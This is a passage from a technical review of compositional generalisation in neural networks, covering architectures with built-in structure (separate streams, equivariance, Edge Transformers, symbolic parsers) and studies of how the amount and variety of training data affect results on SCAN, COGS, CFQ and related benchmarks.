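"Transformer" is also a less specific term than such comparisons assume. Ontañón and colleagues reimplemented their model in another software library and couldn't reproduce some of their own results. The library used different random starting values and normalised each layer's vectors before the main computation instead of after it. They could reproduce the results only after copying these defaults from the first version.

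## Sequence models with built-in structure

Relative position encoding and weight sharing barely restrict what a Transformer can compute, but some researchers have built much stronger assumptions into sequence models. One design separates word meaning from word order, another forces the network to treat certain words as interchangeable, a third gives every pair of words its own vector, and a fourth combines meanings with fixed rules. Each raised scores on at least one of the benchmarks, but the gains often haven't carried over to other tests.

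### Separate streams for meaning and order

In a recurrent encoder with attention, the vector for each word does two jobs. It helps the decoder decide which word to attend to, and it determines what the decoder writes. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, gave each job its own stream:

- The meaning stream computes *m*ⱼ = *W x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ identifies word *j* and *W* is a learned matrix. This vector depends on no other word.
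- The order stream reads the sentence with one LSTM forwards and another backwards. Its vector *h*ⱼ joins the forward state just before word *j* to the backward state just after it, so *h*ⱼ describes the word's surroundings and leaves out the word itself.

At output step *i*, the decoder compares its state *s*ᵢ with the order vectors and averages the meaning vectors accordingly:

αᵢⱼ = softmax over *j* of (*s*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ)

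*d*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *m*ⱼ

The decoder chooses the next action from *d*ᵢ alone. A word's context can therefore affect when the decoder translates it, but not how. The order vector for "jump" in "jump twice" is the same as the one for "walk" in "walk twice", because the surrounding words are the same. If the decoder attends to "jump" twice, it writes JUMP JUMP. The protection isn't complete, since the order vector for "twice" still depends on the word before it.

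On SCAN's "jump" split, the best version averaged 91.1 per cent over five runs, against 69.2 for the convolutional network. Russin and colleagues then ran it 25 times and got a mean of 78.4 and a median of 91.0, so some runs failed badly. It scored 15.2 per cent on the length split, no better than ordinary recurrent networks. Accuracy on "jump" fell when they gave the meaning stream access to neighbouring words as well, which supports their reason for separating the streams. Letting order information reach the output directly did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because the network did not use it.

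SCAN suits this assumption unusually well because "jump" means JUMP in every command. In ordinary translation, the right word often depends on context. English "bank", for instance, has different French translations for a river and for money.

### Swapping words

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, a 2020 paper, proposed that compositionality is a form of equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant to a set of exchanges if, for every exchange *g* in the set,

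*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Exchanging words in the input and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then exchanging the matching actions. Let *g* exchange "walk" with "jump" and WALK with JUMP. A network that has learned "walk twice" then has no choice about "jump twice":

*f*("jump twice") = *f*(*g* · "walk twice") = *g* · *f*("walk twice") = *g* · (WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP

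Any network *f* can be turned into an equivariant one, *F*, by averaging over the set *G* of exchanges, provided that *G* is a group (it includes the exchange that undoes each exchange, and any two in a row):

*F*(*x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ *g*⁻¹ · *f*(*g* · *x*)

Here the network processes every exchanged version of the command, and *g*⁻¹ undoes the exchange in each output before the average. Gordon and colleagues instead built equivariance into the layers with group convolutions, which apply the same parameters to all the exchanged versions. Both methods need more computation as the number of exchanges grows. According to *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023), this had limited equivariant fine-tuning of pretrained models to small groups. The paper extended SCAN to a group of size eight to test a method that needs less computation.

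The equivariant model got 99.1 per cent on "jump" and 92.0 on "around right". Part of that gap may come from the commands. No SCAN command has more than two verbs, so some exchange among the four action verbs always turns a "jump" command into one from the training set. For "around right", the corresponding exchange is "left" with "right", but this turns "walk around right and run around left" into "walk around left and run around right", which the training set also leaves out. About a sixth of the test commands are like this, and equivariance does not determine the model's output on them from the training data.

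It doesn't help with length either, since an exchange never changes how long a command is. The model got 15.9 per cent on the length split. The researcher must also list which words are interchangeable and which actions go with them, which gives the model much of what a network would otherwise have to learn to pass the "jump" test.

### A vector for every pair of words

A Transformer has one vector per token. For it to work out that Ann is Cem's grandmother, Ann's vector has to record both that she is a mother and whose mother she is. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021) argued in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* that storing both facts in one vector makes systematic rules harder to learn. Their Edge Transformer keeps a vector *x*ᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of tokens. If the input is a graph, *x*ᵢⱼ starts as a code for the label on the edge from *i* to *j*. If it is a sentence,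 *x*ᵢⱼ starts as a code for the distance between the two words, and *x*ᵢᵢ also includes the word itself.

Each layer updates a pair through every possible third token *l*:

- query and key: *q*ᵢₗ = *W*_q *x*ᵢₗ and *k*ₗⱼ = *W*_k *x*ₗⱼ
- weight: αᵢₗⱼ = softmax over *l* of (*q*ᵢₗ · *k*ₗⱼ / √*d*)
- value: *v*ᵢₗⱼ = *V*₁*x*ᵢₗ ⊙ *V*₂*x*ₗⱼ
- update: *a*ᵢⱼ = *W*_o Σₗ αᵢₗⱼ *v*ᵢₗⱼ

The *W* and *V* matrices are learned, *d* is the length of the vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The layer adds *a*ᵢⱼ to *x*ᵢⱼ and passes the result through a small network. If *x*ᵢₗ encodes "*i* is the mother of *l*" and *x*ₗⱼ encodes "*l* is the mother of *j*", their product can encode "*i* is the grandmother of *j*". The design assumes that the relation between two things follows from their relations to a third. The model has to learn which relations combine into which, since the design contains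 no explicit rules.

With *n* tokens there are *n*² pairs and *n* possible third tokens for each pair, so time and memory grow as *n*³. Bergen and colleagues could handle inputs of about a hundred tokens. For CFQ they dropped the training questions whose queries had more than 50 tokens, and a training run still took one or two days on four GPUs.

The CLUTRR data set tests relational reasoning with family trees in which the model has to infer a missing relation. After training on chains of two to four relations, the Edge Transformer got 92.1 per cent right on chains of ten. Computing each value from *x*ᵢₗ alone, instead of combining two edges, lowered its accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Training the full model only on chains of two or three relations lowered its accuracy to 58.1 per cent.

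The Edge Transformer's results on CFQ depend heavily on the form of the output. When the model only had to find the grammatical links between words, it got 97.4, 89.5 and 89.1 per cent of questions completely right on the three hardest splits, compared with 80.1, 68.6 and 59.4 per cent for a Universal Transformer. When the output was the usual database query, the Edge Transformer averaged 24.7 per cent and the Universal Transformer 21.3 per cent. This fits the suspicion of Ontañón and colleagues that much of the difficulty lies in generating the output.

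The Edge Transformer scored 87.4 per cent on COGS by labelling words and the links between them, nine points more than the best comparable Transformer. A model that got all the lexical cases right and nothing else would score almost as high, so this is weak evidence of progress on new phrase structures. A version that computed each value from a single edge did just as well (87.8 per cent), so combining edges, the most distinctive part of the design, can't explain the gain.

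### Neural networks with symbolic rules

Semantic parsers of the fourth type use neural networks to analyse the sentence and fixed rules to build its meaning. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* and the other designs above change what a network can easily learn, whereas here the combining step isn't learned at all. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, by Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, applied one such system, the AM parser, to COGS. It works in three steps:

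1. A neural tagger gives each word a small piece of a graph. "Ate" gets a piece with two empty slots, one for the eater and one for the thing eaten.
2. A neural dependency parser predicts a tree that links the words.
3. An algebra with two operations evaluates the tree. *Apply* puts one piece into another's empty slot, and *modify* attaches a piece such as "on the plate" to a noun.

The operations work the same way wherever a phrase occurs. Once the networks have produced the right pieces and tree for "The cake on the table burned", the correct meaning follows, even though no training sentence had a modified subject. The table gives percentages on COGS for the AM parser, for BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence Transformer, and for LeAR, a 2021 parser that also has an algebra built in. BART and the AM parser were trained on 100 examples of each word tested in a new context, and LeAR was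 trained on one.

| Case | BART | AM parser | LeAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0 | 78 | 93 |
| Deeply nested clauses | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Deeply nested prepositional phrases | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| All 21 cases | 83 | 98 | 99 |

Giving BART the correct grammatical tree as part of its input didn't help with the structural cases. Its errors also differed from the AM parser's. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", the AM parser tended to treat the house as the one screaming, because "house" is the noun nearest the verb. BART produced a formula in which the baby screamed the tray, reusing a pattern learned from sentences with modified objects.

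The parser needed information about the distance between words to handle nested prepositional phrases in COGS. Without it, the parser got 41 per cent on them, because it hadn't learned that COGS always attaches such a phrase to the noun just before it. It was also less reliable with the original training set, averaging 78.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 23 points. When it made mistakes there, it usually built the right structure but filled in the wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie", which is the opposite of the Transformers' weakness.

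SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, has 17 structural cases. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) explains that some of them need relative clauses or wh-questions, which never occur in SLOG's training data. The AM parser scored 70.8 per cent on SLOG, while *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) reports about 40 per cent for end-to-end networks. However, *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that the parser's scores on SLOG's four groups of cases ranged from 20.7 to 99.9 per cent. One possible weakness, raised in the 2026 paper on directionality, is that the parser's algebra came from a task in which word order doesn't matter, so its operations don't record whether a word combines with something to its left or its right.

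On SCAN, the perfect scores also came from models that infer symbolic rules, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out. One of them, LANE, has one module that finds a phrase it can replace with a variable and another that translates the resulting pattern. Such rules are brittle outside artificial languages, because a grammar may have no analysis for an unexpected wording. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) therefore combined a grammar induced from the training data with T5, a pretrained Transformer. The system uses T5's answer only when the grammar has none.

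### From SCAN to CFQ

Many of these designs were responses to SCAN, and a model can fit SCAN closely without being better at composition in general. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) examined this by collecting the published SCAN scores and running several models on the hardest splits of SCAN and CFQ. From the designs inspired by SCAN, the researchers chose CGPS (2019), which had nearly solved the "jump" split. It has two streams much like those of Russin and colleagues, plus a regulariser on the encodings that makes the results more stable. The researchers also fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

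The table gives accuracy in per cent, with MCD for the hardest splits and a dash where no score was available.

| Model | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| Separate streams (Russin and colleagues) | 91.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 | – | – |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Equivariant (Gordon and colleagues) | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 | – | – |
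| LANE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| T5-small, not pretrained | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small, pretrained | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-11B, pretrained | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |

CGPS was nearly perfect on "jump", but on CFQ it scored less than half as high as the plain Transformer. Furrer and colleagues expected only small gains on CFQ, because exchanging single words solves few of its hardest questions. That doesn't explain why CGPS did worse than networks with no special design, or why its shortfall was even larger on splits of moderate divergence. They concluded that the mechanism itself can hurt performance when the distribution of combinations changes. The way they adapted CGPS to CFQ may also have contributed. CGPS assumes that every output symbol corresponds to an input word, so they had to add tokens before each question to stand for the parts of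 the query that have no counterpart in it.

Pretraining, by contrast, helped on both data sets. Furrer and colleagues suggest that it places similar words close together in the network's representations, so that "jump" already resembles "walk" before the model reads any SCAN commands. Lake and Baroni had found that their recurrent networks lacked this resemblance. Pretraining gave smaller gains when a test required exchanging whole phrases, and lowered accuracy on the length split by 8.5 points on average.

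The comparison covers only one of the four designs directly. Nobody had run Russin and colleagues' separate-stream model or the equivariant model on CFQ, and Furrer and colleagues thought LANE would need substantial changes before it could be run there. LeAR later set a new record on CFQ, so at least one parser with a built-in algebra did well on both CFQ and COGS.

### gSCAN and a general Transformer

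Grounded SCAN (gSCAN) extends SCAN with a grid world. The model reads a command such as "walk to a red circle hesitantly" and a six-by-six grid of objects, then outputs the actions that carry out the command. Several groups designed models specifically for gSCAN's held-out combinations. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, instead used a fairly standard Transformer with one stream for the command and another for the grid. Each stream attends to the other (cross-modal attention). The table gives results for some of the splits, in per cent.

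| Held-out combination | General Transformer | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares as the target | 99.3 | 81.1 |
| Size-2 circles described as "small" | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| "Cautiously", after one training example | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.2 | 33.6 |

The general model beat the specialised ones on five of the eight test sets. On the two adverb splits, it moved to the right object in 98 and 88 per cent of cases but performed the wrong sequence of actions. Its errors therefore came mainly from failing to combine "pull" with "while spinning", not from misunderstanding the picture. Earlier networks had similarly failed to combine "jump" with "twice".

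Attention in both directions is itself an architectural choice, and removing it cut accuracy on red squares from 99 to 32 per cent. But it isn't always the better choice. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle" and held out certain directions. The model got 59 and 50 per cent on the two new-direction tests with cross-modal attention, and 86 and 87 per cent without it. The version with attention was more accurate on familiar directions, so a researcher relying on ordinary test data would have picked the one that generalised worse.

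### Relations that don't form a path

The Edge Transformer did well on CLUTRR, and several more specialised models have done even better. But all CLUTRR problems have the same form, and a model can find how two people are related by following a chain of relations from one to the other and combining them step by step. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoRA, a benchmark where this isn't enough.

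Suppose John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve. If anyone with a schoolmate is under age, and children under age live with their parents, then Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome runs through John, but the conclusion also depends on John's link to Eve, which is not on that path. Das and colleagues call such links off-path edges. Training problems require at most two of them, and the hardest test problems require three or more.

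Some path-based models couldn't attempt the task. Of those that could, the two versions of the Edge Transformer gave a completely correct answer to about 89 and 90 per cent of problems like those in training, but only 6 and 4 per cent of problems with more off-path edges. The graph neural networks, which pass information along the links, never got above 5 per cent on problems with more off-path edges. Das and colleagues then made a second version of the task in which every test problem is a combination of training problems, so a model that composes correctly can solve all of them, but the models still failed.

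The Edge Transformer can represent the reasoning these problems need. Its vector for the pair (John, John) can take in John's link to Eve, and later layers can pass that on to the pair (Mary, John) and then to (Mary, Rome). But when trained on problems with one or two such detours, it didn't learn a procedure that works for three or four. OpenAI's o3, a very different model released in 2025 and designed for reasoning, also had trouble. It received all the rules in its prompt and was almost perfect on problems with no off-path edges, but its accuracy dropped sharply on problems with three.

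### Attribute Invariant Networks

A study of image models gives the best recent evidence that built-in structure can help with little overhead. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 networks on six data sets to name several attributes of a picture, such as shape, colour and size. They controlled the difficulty of each split with a number *c*. Every test picture shares at least *c* attributes with some training picture. With three attributes and *c* = 2, small blue cubes may be missing from training, but small blue balls and small red cubes are present. A network that treats "small blue" as a single unit can still succeed. With *c* = 1, some test pictures share at most one attribute with any training picture, so that shortcut fails.

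Nearly every network was perfect on familiar combinations, and accuracy mostly fell as *c* decreased. Most networks solved *c* = 2 on some data sets and struggled at *c* = 1. Training for up to 240 times as many steps gave similar results. Pretrained networks generally did worse than those trained from scratch, whereas pretraining helped T5 on SCAN and CFQ. Using an entirely separate network for each attribute beat the strongest general-purpose design by 21 points on average, but it multiplied the number of parameters.

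Camposampiero and colleagues looked for a smaller version. In their Attribute Invariant Network, each attribute has its own first layer and output layer, and all attributes share the large network in between. The shared network processes shape features and colour features in separate passes, so errors in naming the colour never change the layer that extracts shape features. The table gives accuracy at the hardest compositional setting for a standard image network (ResNet-18) and its two modified versions.

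| | Standard | Attribute Invariant | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | none | 6–16% | 300–600% |
| I-RAVEN (abstract puzzles) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

The average gain over the standard network was 23 points. This agrees with D'Amario and colleagues' finding that separate image encoders for each type of attribute help module networks, and it shows that most of the network need not be separate. The design still fails on nearly half of the new combinations in CLEVR and more than half in Cars3D. The researcher must also know the attributes in advance and label every training picture with them, which is much harder for photographs, where the relevant attributes may be unclear or unknown.

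## The amount and variety of training data

Equivariant models, parsers with a built-in algebra and Attribute Invariant Networks all require the researcher to know the task's structure in advance. The rival view is that a standard network can learn this structure if its training data are large and varied enough. On this view, networks failed on SCAN, SQOOP and COGS because the training sets were small and unusually uniform. Memorising also takes more capacity as the number of combinations grows, whereas a general rule stays short.

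"More data" can mean three things, and a researcher can increase each of them separately:

- the number of examples, such as more pictures for the same 144 SQOOP questions
- the number of distinct combinations, such as more partners for each SQOOP object
- the variety of rules, such as more ways of building a noun phrase

D'Amario and colleagues' networks trained on digits did not improve when given ten times as many examples of the same combinations, while several networks did better on SQOOP when each object was paired with more of the other objects in training. The evidence therefore favours adding new combinations and rules over adding more examples of the same ones.

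### Plain networks and exponentially many tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, made the most direct case for scale. They worked with families of tasks in which each task combines up to *K* out of *M* modules. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32. In their main family, which they call the hyperteacher, each module is a matrix of random weights Θₘ, and the correct output for an input *x* is

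*f*(*x*) = Ω ReLU(Σₘ *z*ₘ Θₘ *x*)

Here *x* is a list of 16 numbers and Ω is a fixed output matrix. The number *z*ₘ is between 0.5 and 1 if module *m* is part of the task and 0 if it isn't. Because the matrices are added before the ReLU, a learner can't get the answer by solving the task for each module and adding the results.

The learner was a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with no modules, attention or shared parameters. Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some tasks and tested it on others, each time giving it *x* and a description of the task. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that always gives the average answer.

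Between 12.5 and 99.9 per cent of the tasks were held out from training. Results on the held-out tasks improved as the task families grew and as training covered a larger share of each family. The number of training tasks needed for an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger networks generalised better, although they had more capacity to memorise.

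The researchers drew fresh inputs throughout training, so the supply of examples was never limited. They increased the number of distinct combinations and the size of the network. The results therefore don't conflict with D'Amario and colleagues' finding.

The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules and up to 3 per task, R² on new tasks was at least 0.95 for all six forms tested, including a sentence naming the modules and a set of worked examples. The researchers found the same pattern in a second family of tasks, in which an agent in a grid world has to act on a mixture of preferences, though accuracy was lower, at 82 to 92 per cent.

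### A compact solution exists

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a plain network can represent the general solution without an exponential number of neurons. For any error ε, some multilayer perceptron approximates the hyperteacher to within ε, and the number of neurons it needs grows only in proportion to 1/√ε + *M*. Their proof builds the network in three steps:

1. The first layer computes the combined matrix Σₘ *z*ₘ Θₘ. This is a weighted sum, and it takes a number of neurons proportional to *M*.
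2. The next layers multiply the entries of this matrix by the entries of *x*. A ReLU network can't multiply directly, but *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²) / 4, and the network can approximate a square by joining points on its curve with straight lines. With *n* lines the error is at most 1/*n*², so 100 lines are enough for an error of 0.0001.
3. The last layers add up the products and apply the ReLU and Ω.

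Going from 16 modules to 32 roughly doubles the neurons in the first step but raises the number of three-module tasks from 560 to 4,960. The general solution's advantage over a memorised list therefore grows with the number of modules.

The theorem does not show that training finds this solution. Redhardt and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, but leave open when it is guaranteed to find this one. MAC's results on SQOOP show why this matters, since only a few of its runs found a systematic solution. The theorem also does not establish how many training tasks a network needs.

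### Connected support

Which combinations the training set contains can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose objects come in four colours and four shapes, giving 16 kinds, and an object's price is the sum of a price for its colour and a price for its shape. The table shows two possible training sets, A and B. Each contains eight kinds of object and includes every colour and every shape twice.

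| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | A, B | A, B | | |
| **Blue** | A | A, B | B | |
| **Green** | | | A, B | A, B |
| **Grey** | B | | A | A, B |

Set B determines the price of a red triangle, which equals the price of a red circle minus that of a blue circle plus that of a blue triangle. Set A does not determine it, because red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and grey only with triangles and stars. Adding 5 to the prices of red and blue and subtracting 5 from the prices of square and circle would leave all eight training prices unchanged but make a red triangle 5 more expensive.

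Set B has connected support, meaning that any two training combinations are joined by a chain in which each combination shares a part with the next. Schug and colleagues' proof requires this condition, in the form that the modules must not split into groups that are never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues extend the negative half of that result, that generalisation can fail without connected support, to every kind of learner. Two different hyperteachers can then give the same outputs on all the training tasks, so no network can be guaranteed to generalise, however well it fits those tasks.

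Experiments by Redhardt and colleagues agree with this. With 16 modules and up to 3 per task, perceptrons generalised poorly when the support was disconnected or when one module never appeared in training. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but accuracy dropped noticeably when some modules appeared in only one training task each. They suggest that a network can memorise a module that appears so rarely. SCAN's "jump" and the rare words in COGS are similar cases.

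### Volume and variety in images

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested separately how the number of examples and the number of combinations affect image recognition. Each picture has two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, with *n* values each. In training, each value appears with only *k* values of the other attribute, much like the partners in SQOOP, so the training set covers *n* × *k* of the *n*² possible pairs. The pictures also vary in unlabelled ways, such as position. For most experiments the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to name both attributes. They chose the best point in each training run using the test results, so the scores are optimistic.

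When each attribute had three values, and each value was paired in training with two values of the other attribute, the network was nearly perfect on familiar pairs but often failed on new ones. In each data set it still recognised one attribute of the new pairs fairly well, but its accuracy on the other usually fell much more. For example, its accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78 per cent.

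Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of training pictures, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two data sets and up to 120,000 on two others. The gap between familiar and new pairs stayed at 60 to 80 per cent. It was hard for more data to help here, because each value had only one partner. If red objects are always square and square objects are always red, a model can't tell from the pictures which label goes with the colour and which with the shape. The support of the training data is also disconnected. D'Amario and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on the effect of volume, because its training sets were less extreme.

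Variety did help. Accuracy on new pairs rose when each value had more partners, and also when the attributes had more values and training left out only one partner for each. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

- When training covered up to about 10 per cent of the pairs, the network's features didn't identify the attributes reliably, and accuracy on new pairs was at chance.
- Between 25 and 75 per cent, a simple classifier could read both attributes from the features, and accuracy on new pairs was 60 to 80 per cent.
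- Above 75 per cent, accuracy on new pairs was over 90 per cent on most of the data sets.

The image models needed three quarters of all the pairs, whereas Redhardt and colleagues' networks could generalise from a small fraction of the tasks. Part of the difference may be due to the absolute number of combinations seen in training. With ten values per attribute there are only 100 pairs, so 10 per cent coverage is ten pairs, but a thousandth of a million tasks is a thousand tasks. The image models also have to extract the attributes from pixels, which the hyperteacher tasks don't require.

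A large collection of real images is not necessarily varied. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a very large set of captioned images, and found few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

### Inside networks that generalise

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether the parts of a task can be read from a network's internal activity. They trained a linear decoder, which predicts each *z*ₘ as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, and tested it on held-out tasks. In networks that generalised, its R² was between 0.90 and 0.99. Across different amounts of data, task descriptions and model sizes, networks whose task parts were easier to decode also generalised better. Networks that failed to generalise had lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the parts. In the terms of Vegner and colleagues,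 behavioural and representational systematicity were correlated.

Four text-to-image models showed a similar but weaker pattern. They succeeded more often on types of prompt whose parts were easier to decode from the model's activations (R² between 0.49 and 0.76). One prompt, for example, was for a panda with a Hawaiian shirt and melons for eyes.

In their third phase, Uselis and colleagues found that the features became linearly factored, meaning that the vector for a red square is close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". They proved that if the features are exactly factored in this way and the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent, two partners per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every new pair right. With ten values per attribute, that is 20 of the 100 pairs. Their own networks developed such features only after training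 on most of the pairs, so the proof doesn't show how to learn these features from few pairs. Pretrained vision models had this structure only in part. With two partners per value, the best of them got over 90 per cent on at least one attribute in every data set, but none was perfect throughout.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured how far a network's internal states follow the structure of its input. A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation, so that combining two things and then mapping the result is the same as mapping each and then combining. Let Φ(*e*) be the network's internal vector for an expression *e*. Their homomorphism error is the average distance between

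Φ(*e*₁ combined with *e*₂) and Φ(*e*₁) ⋆ Φ(*e*₂)

where ⋆ is an operation fitted to make the two as close as possible. They measured it separately for modifiers, such as "twice", and for connectors, such as "then". The models were very small Transformers trained on SCAN-like commands, and the test commands contained 5 to 12 verbs, more than any in training.

Increasing the number of layers from one to ten made almost no difference. Accuracy was 35 to 47 per cent after training only on commands with a single verb and 40 to 60 per cent after training on commands with up to two verbs, but allowing three or four verbs added little. When An and Du inserted up to 15 kinds of meaningless word into the training commands, accuracy fell from about 47 to 42 per cent and the modifier error rose sixfold. A curve fitted to the modifier error explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Penalising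 the error during training improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.023).

This is weak evidence that the structure causes the generalisation. The accuracies span only a few points, and the penalty may not measure the structure. In An and Du's formula, the vector for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". The fitted operation receives both vectors, so it could reach a low error by averaging them, whatever they represent.

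### Variety of rules

Moisio and colleagues argue that Transformers do badly on structural generalisation because the training data contain too few kinds of structure. They define type diversity as the number of different grammatical rules, or constructors, that build a given type of phrase. One constructor builds the noun phrases "a cat" and "the mice", and another builds "a cat on a mat". Replacing "cat" with "dog" doesn't increase the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding "a cat that slept" does.

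The COGS training set varies much more in its words than in its structures. It has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a common noun and, only in objects, a noun with a prepositional phrase. A Transformer can learn from hundreds of examples that nouns are interchangeable, but the training set contains little evidence that noun phrases are.

Moisio and colleagues tested this on the COGS case in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". They added other constructions to the training set step by step, but never a subject with a prepositional phrase. Each row of the table also includes the training data from the rows above it, and the scores are averages over 12 runs.

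| Training set | Accuracy on the test case (%) |
|---|---|
| Original constructions, with extra sentences to match the largest set | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| Participial phrases in objects too | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| Plural nouns | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
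| Two invented noun-phrase patterns | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

The first row shows that more sentences of the old kinds don't help. The new tenses are a useful control because they add variety but no new ways of building a noun phrase. The change they made was well within the variation between runs.

Moisio and colleagues also tested a competing explanation. The ReCOGS paper had already raised accuracy on this case by adding participial phrases. It suggested that these helped because they gave the network longer subjects, which loosened accidental links between word order and variable numbers in the output. If so, participial phrases in subjects alone should help just as much. But when Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 32.0 per cent with the phrases in both subjects and objects, and 0.2 per cent with the phrases only in subjects. Their explanation is that a network needs to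 see the new phrases in the same positions as the familiar ones before it can treat them as the same type.

### Lexical and structural cases respond alike

SCAN allowed a cleaner comparison, because Moisio and colleagues could give words and structures the same amount of variety. They made 120 training sets of nearly equal size and trained 14 Transformers on each. At each of three levels they held out one constructor, which appeared in training only in a single short command:

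- the verb "jump", with up to 90 invented verbs added to the training set
- the pattern "opposite", with up to 90 invented patterns for combining a verb and a direction
- a pattern that reorders three phrases, with up to 16 others like it

Accuracy was around 0 to 3 per cent when the training data had little variety at the relevant level, and rose to between 60 and 90 per cent when it had more. The effect was much the same at the two structural levels as for verbs. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) had earlier shown the effect of lexical variety. Adding more verbs to SCAN made Transformers almost perfect on the "jump" split.

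Variety at other levels had mixed effects. Adding 90 direction patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 per cent when 10 verbs had been added, but lowered it from 93 to 76 per cent when 90 verbs had been added. The size of the training set was fixed, so more constructors meant fewer examples of each.

These results count against the common conclusion, which Kim and Linzen also drew, that structural generalisation is inherently harder for Transformers than lexical generalisation. The evidence from English-like data is less complete. Moisio and colleagues excluded COGS's two cases of deep nesting, which need variable names that never occur in training. On SLOG, a more varied training set and a simpler output format together raised average accuracy from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from nearly zero to about 35 per cent, but accuracy on relative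 clauses in subjects reached only 1.8 per cent. Moisio and colleagues don't claim that enough variety would make a Transformer perfectly systematic, because accuracy usually levels off before 100 per cent. They used a single set of training settings in each experiment, and scores varied widely between runs.

### The conflict with compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. In the SCAN variants, however, training sets with higher compound divergence gave higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94 for "jump".

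Broader training data can raise compound divergence even when the test set stays the same, because each term of the coefficient in its formula contains *p*^0.1, where *p* is a compound's share of the training set. If a researcher fills most of the training set with new constructions, so that the share of every test compound falls to a tenth of its previous value, each term is multiplied by 0.1^0.1, or about 0.79. The divergence rises, although the network now has more evidence about which phrases are interchangeable. A higher divergence can therefore mean either that the test set is further from the training data or that the training set has broader coverage. Keysers and colleagues' correlation still holds for CFQ, where higher divergence mostly meant that more of the test combinations were missing from training.

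### Entropy as a measure of variety

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, measured variety by how evenly words are distributed. In their version of SCAN, every command consists of two phrases joined by "and" or "after", and each phrase contains one of eight verbs. One verb never occurs in the first phrase in training but always occurs there in testing. What varies is the distribution of verbs in the second phrase, measured by its entropy:

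H = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

H is 0 if the second phrase always contains the held-out verb, and log₂ 8 = 3 if all eight verbs are equally common there. Wold and colleagues increased H in two ways. First, they mixed in the other seven verbs at a growing rate. For example, H is 2.4 if the held-out verb fills half the second phrases and the other seven share the rest equally. Second, they spread the second phrases evenly over one verb, then two, and so on up to eight.

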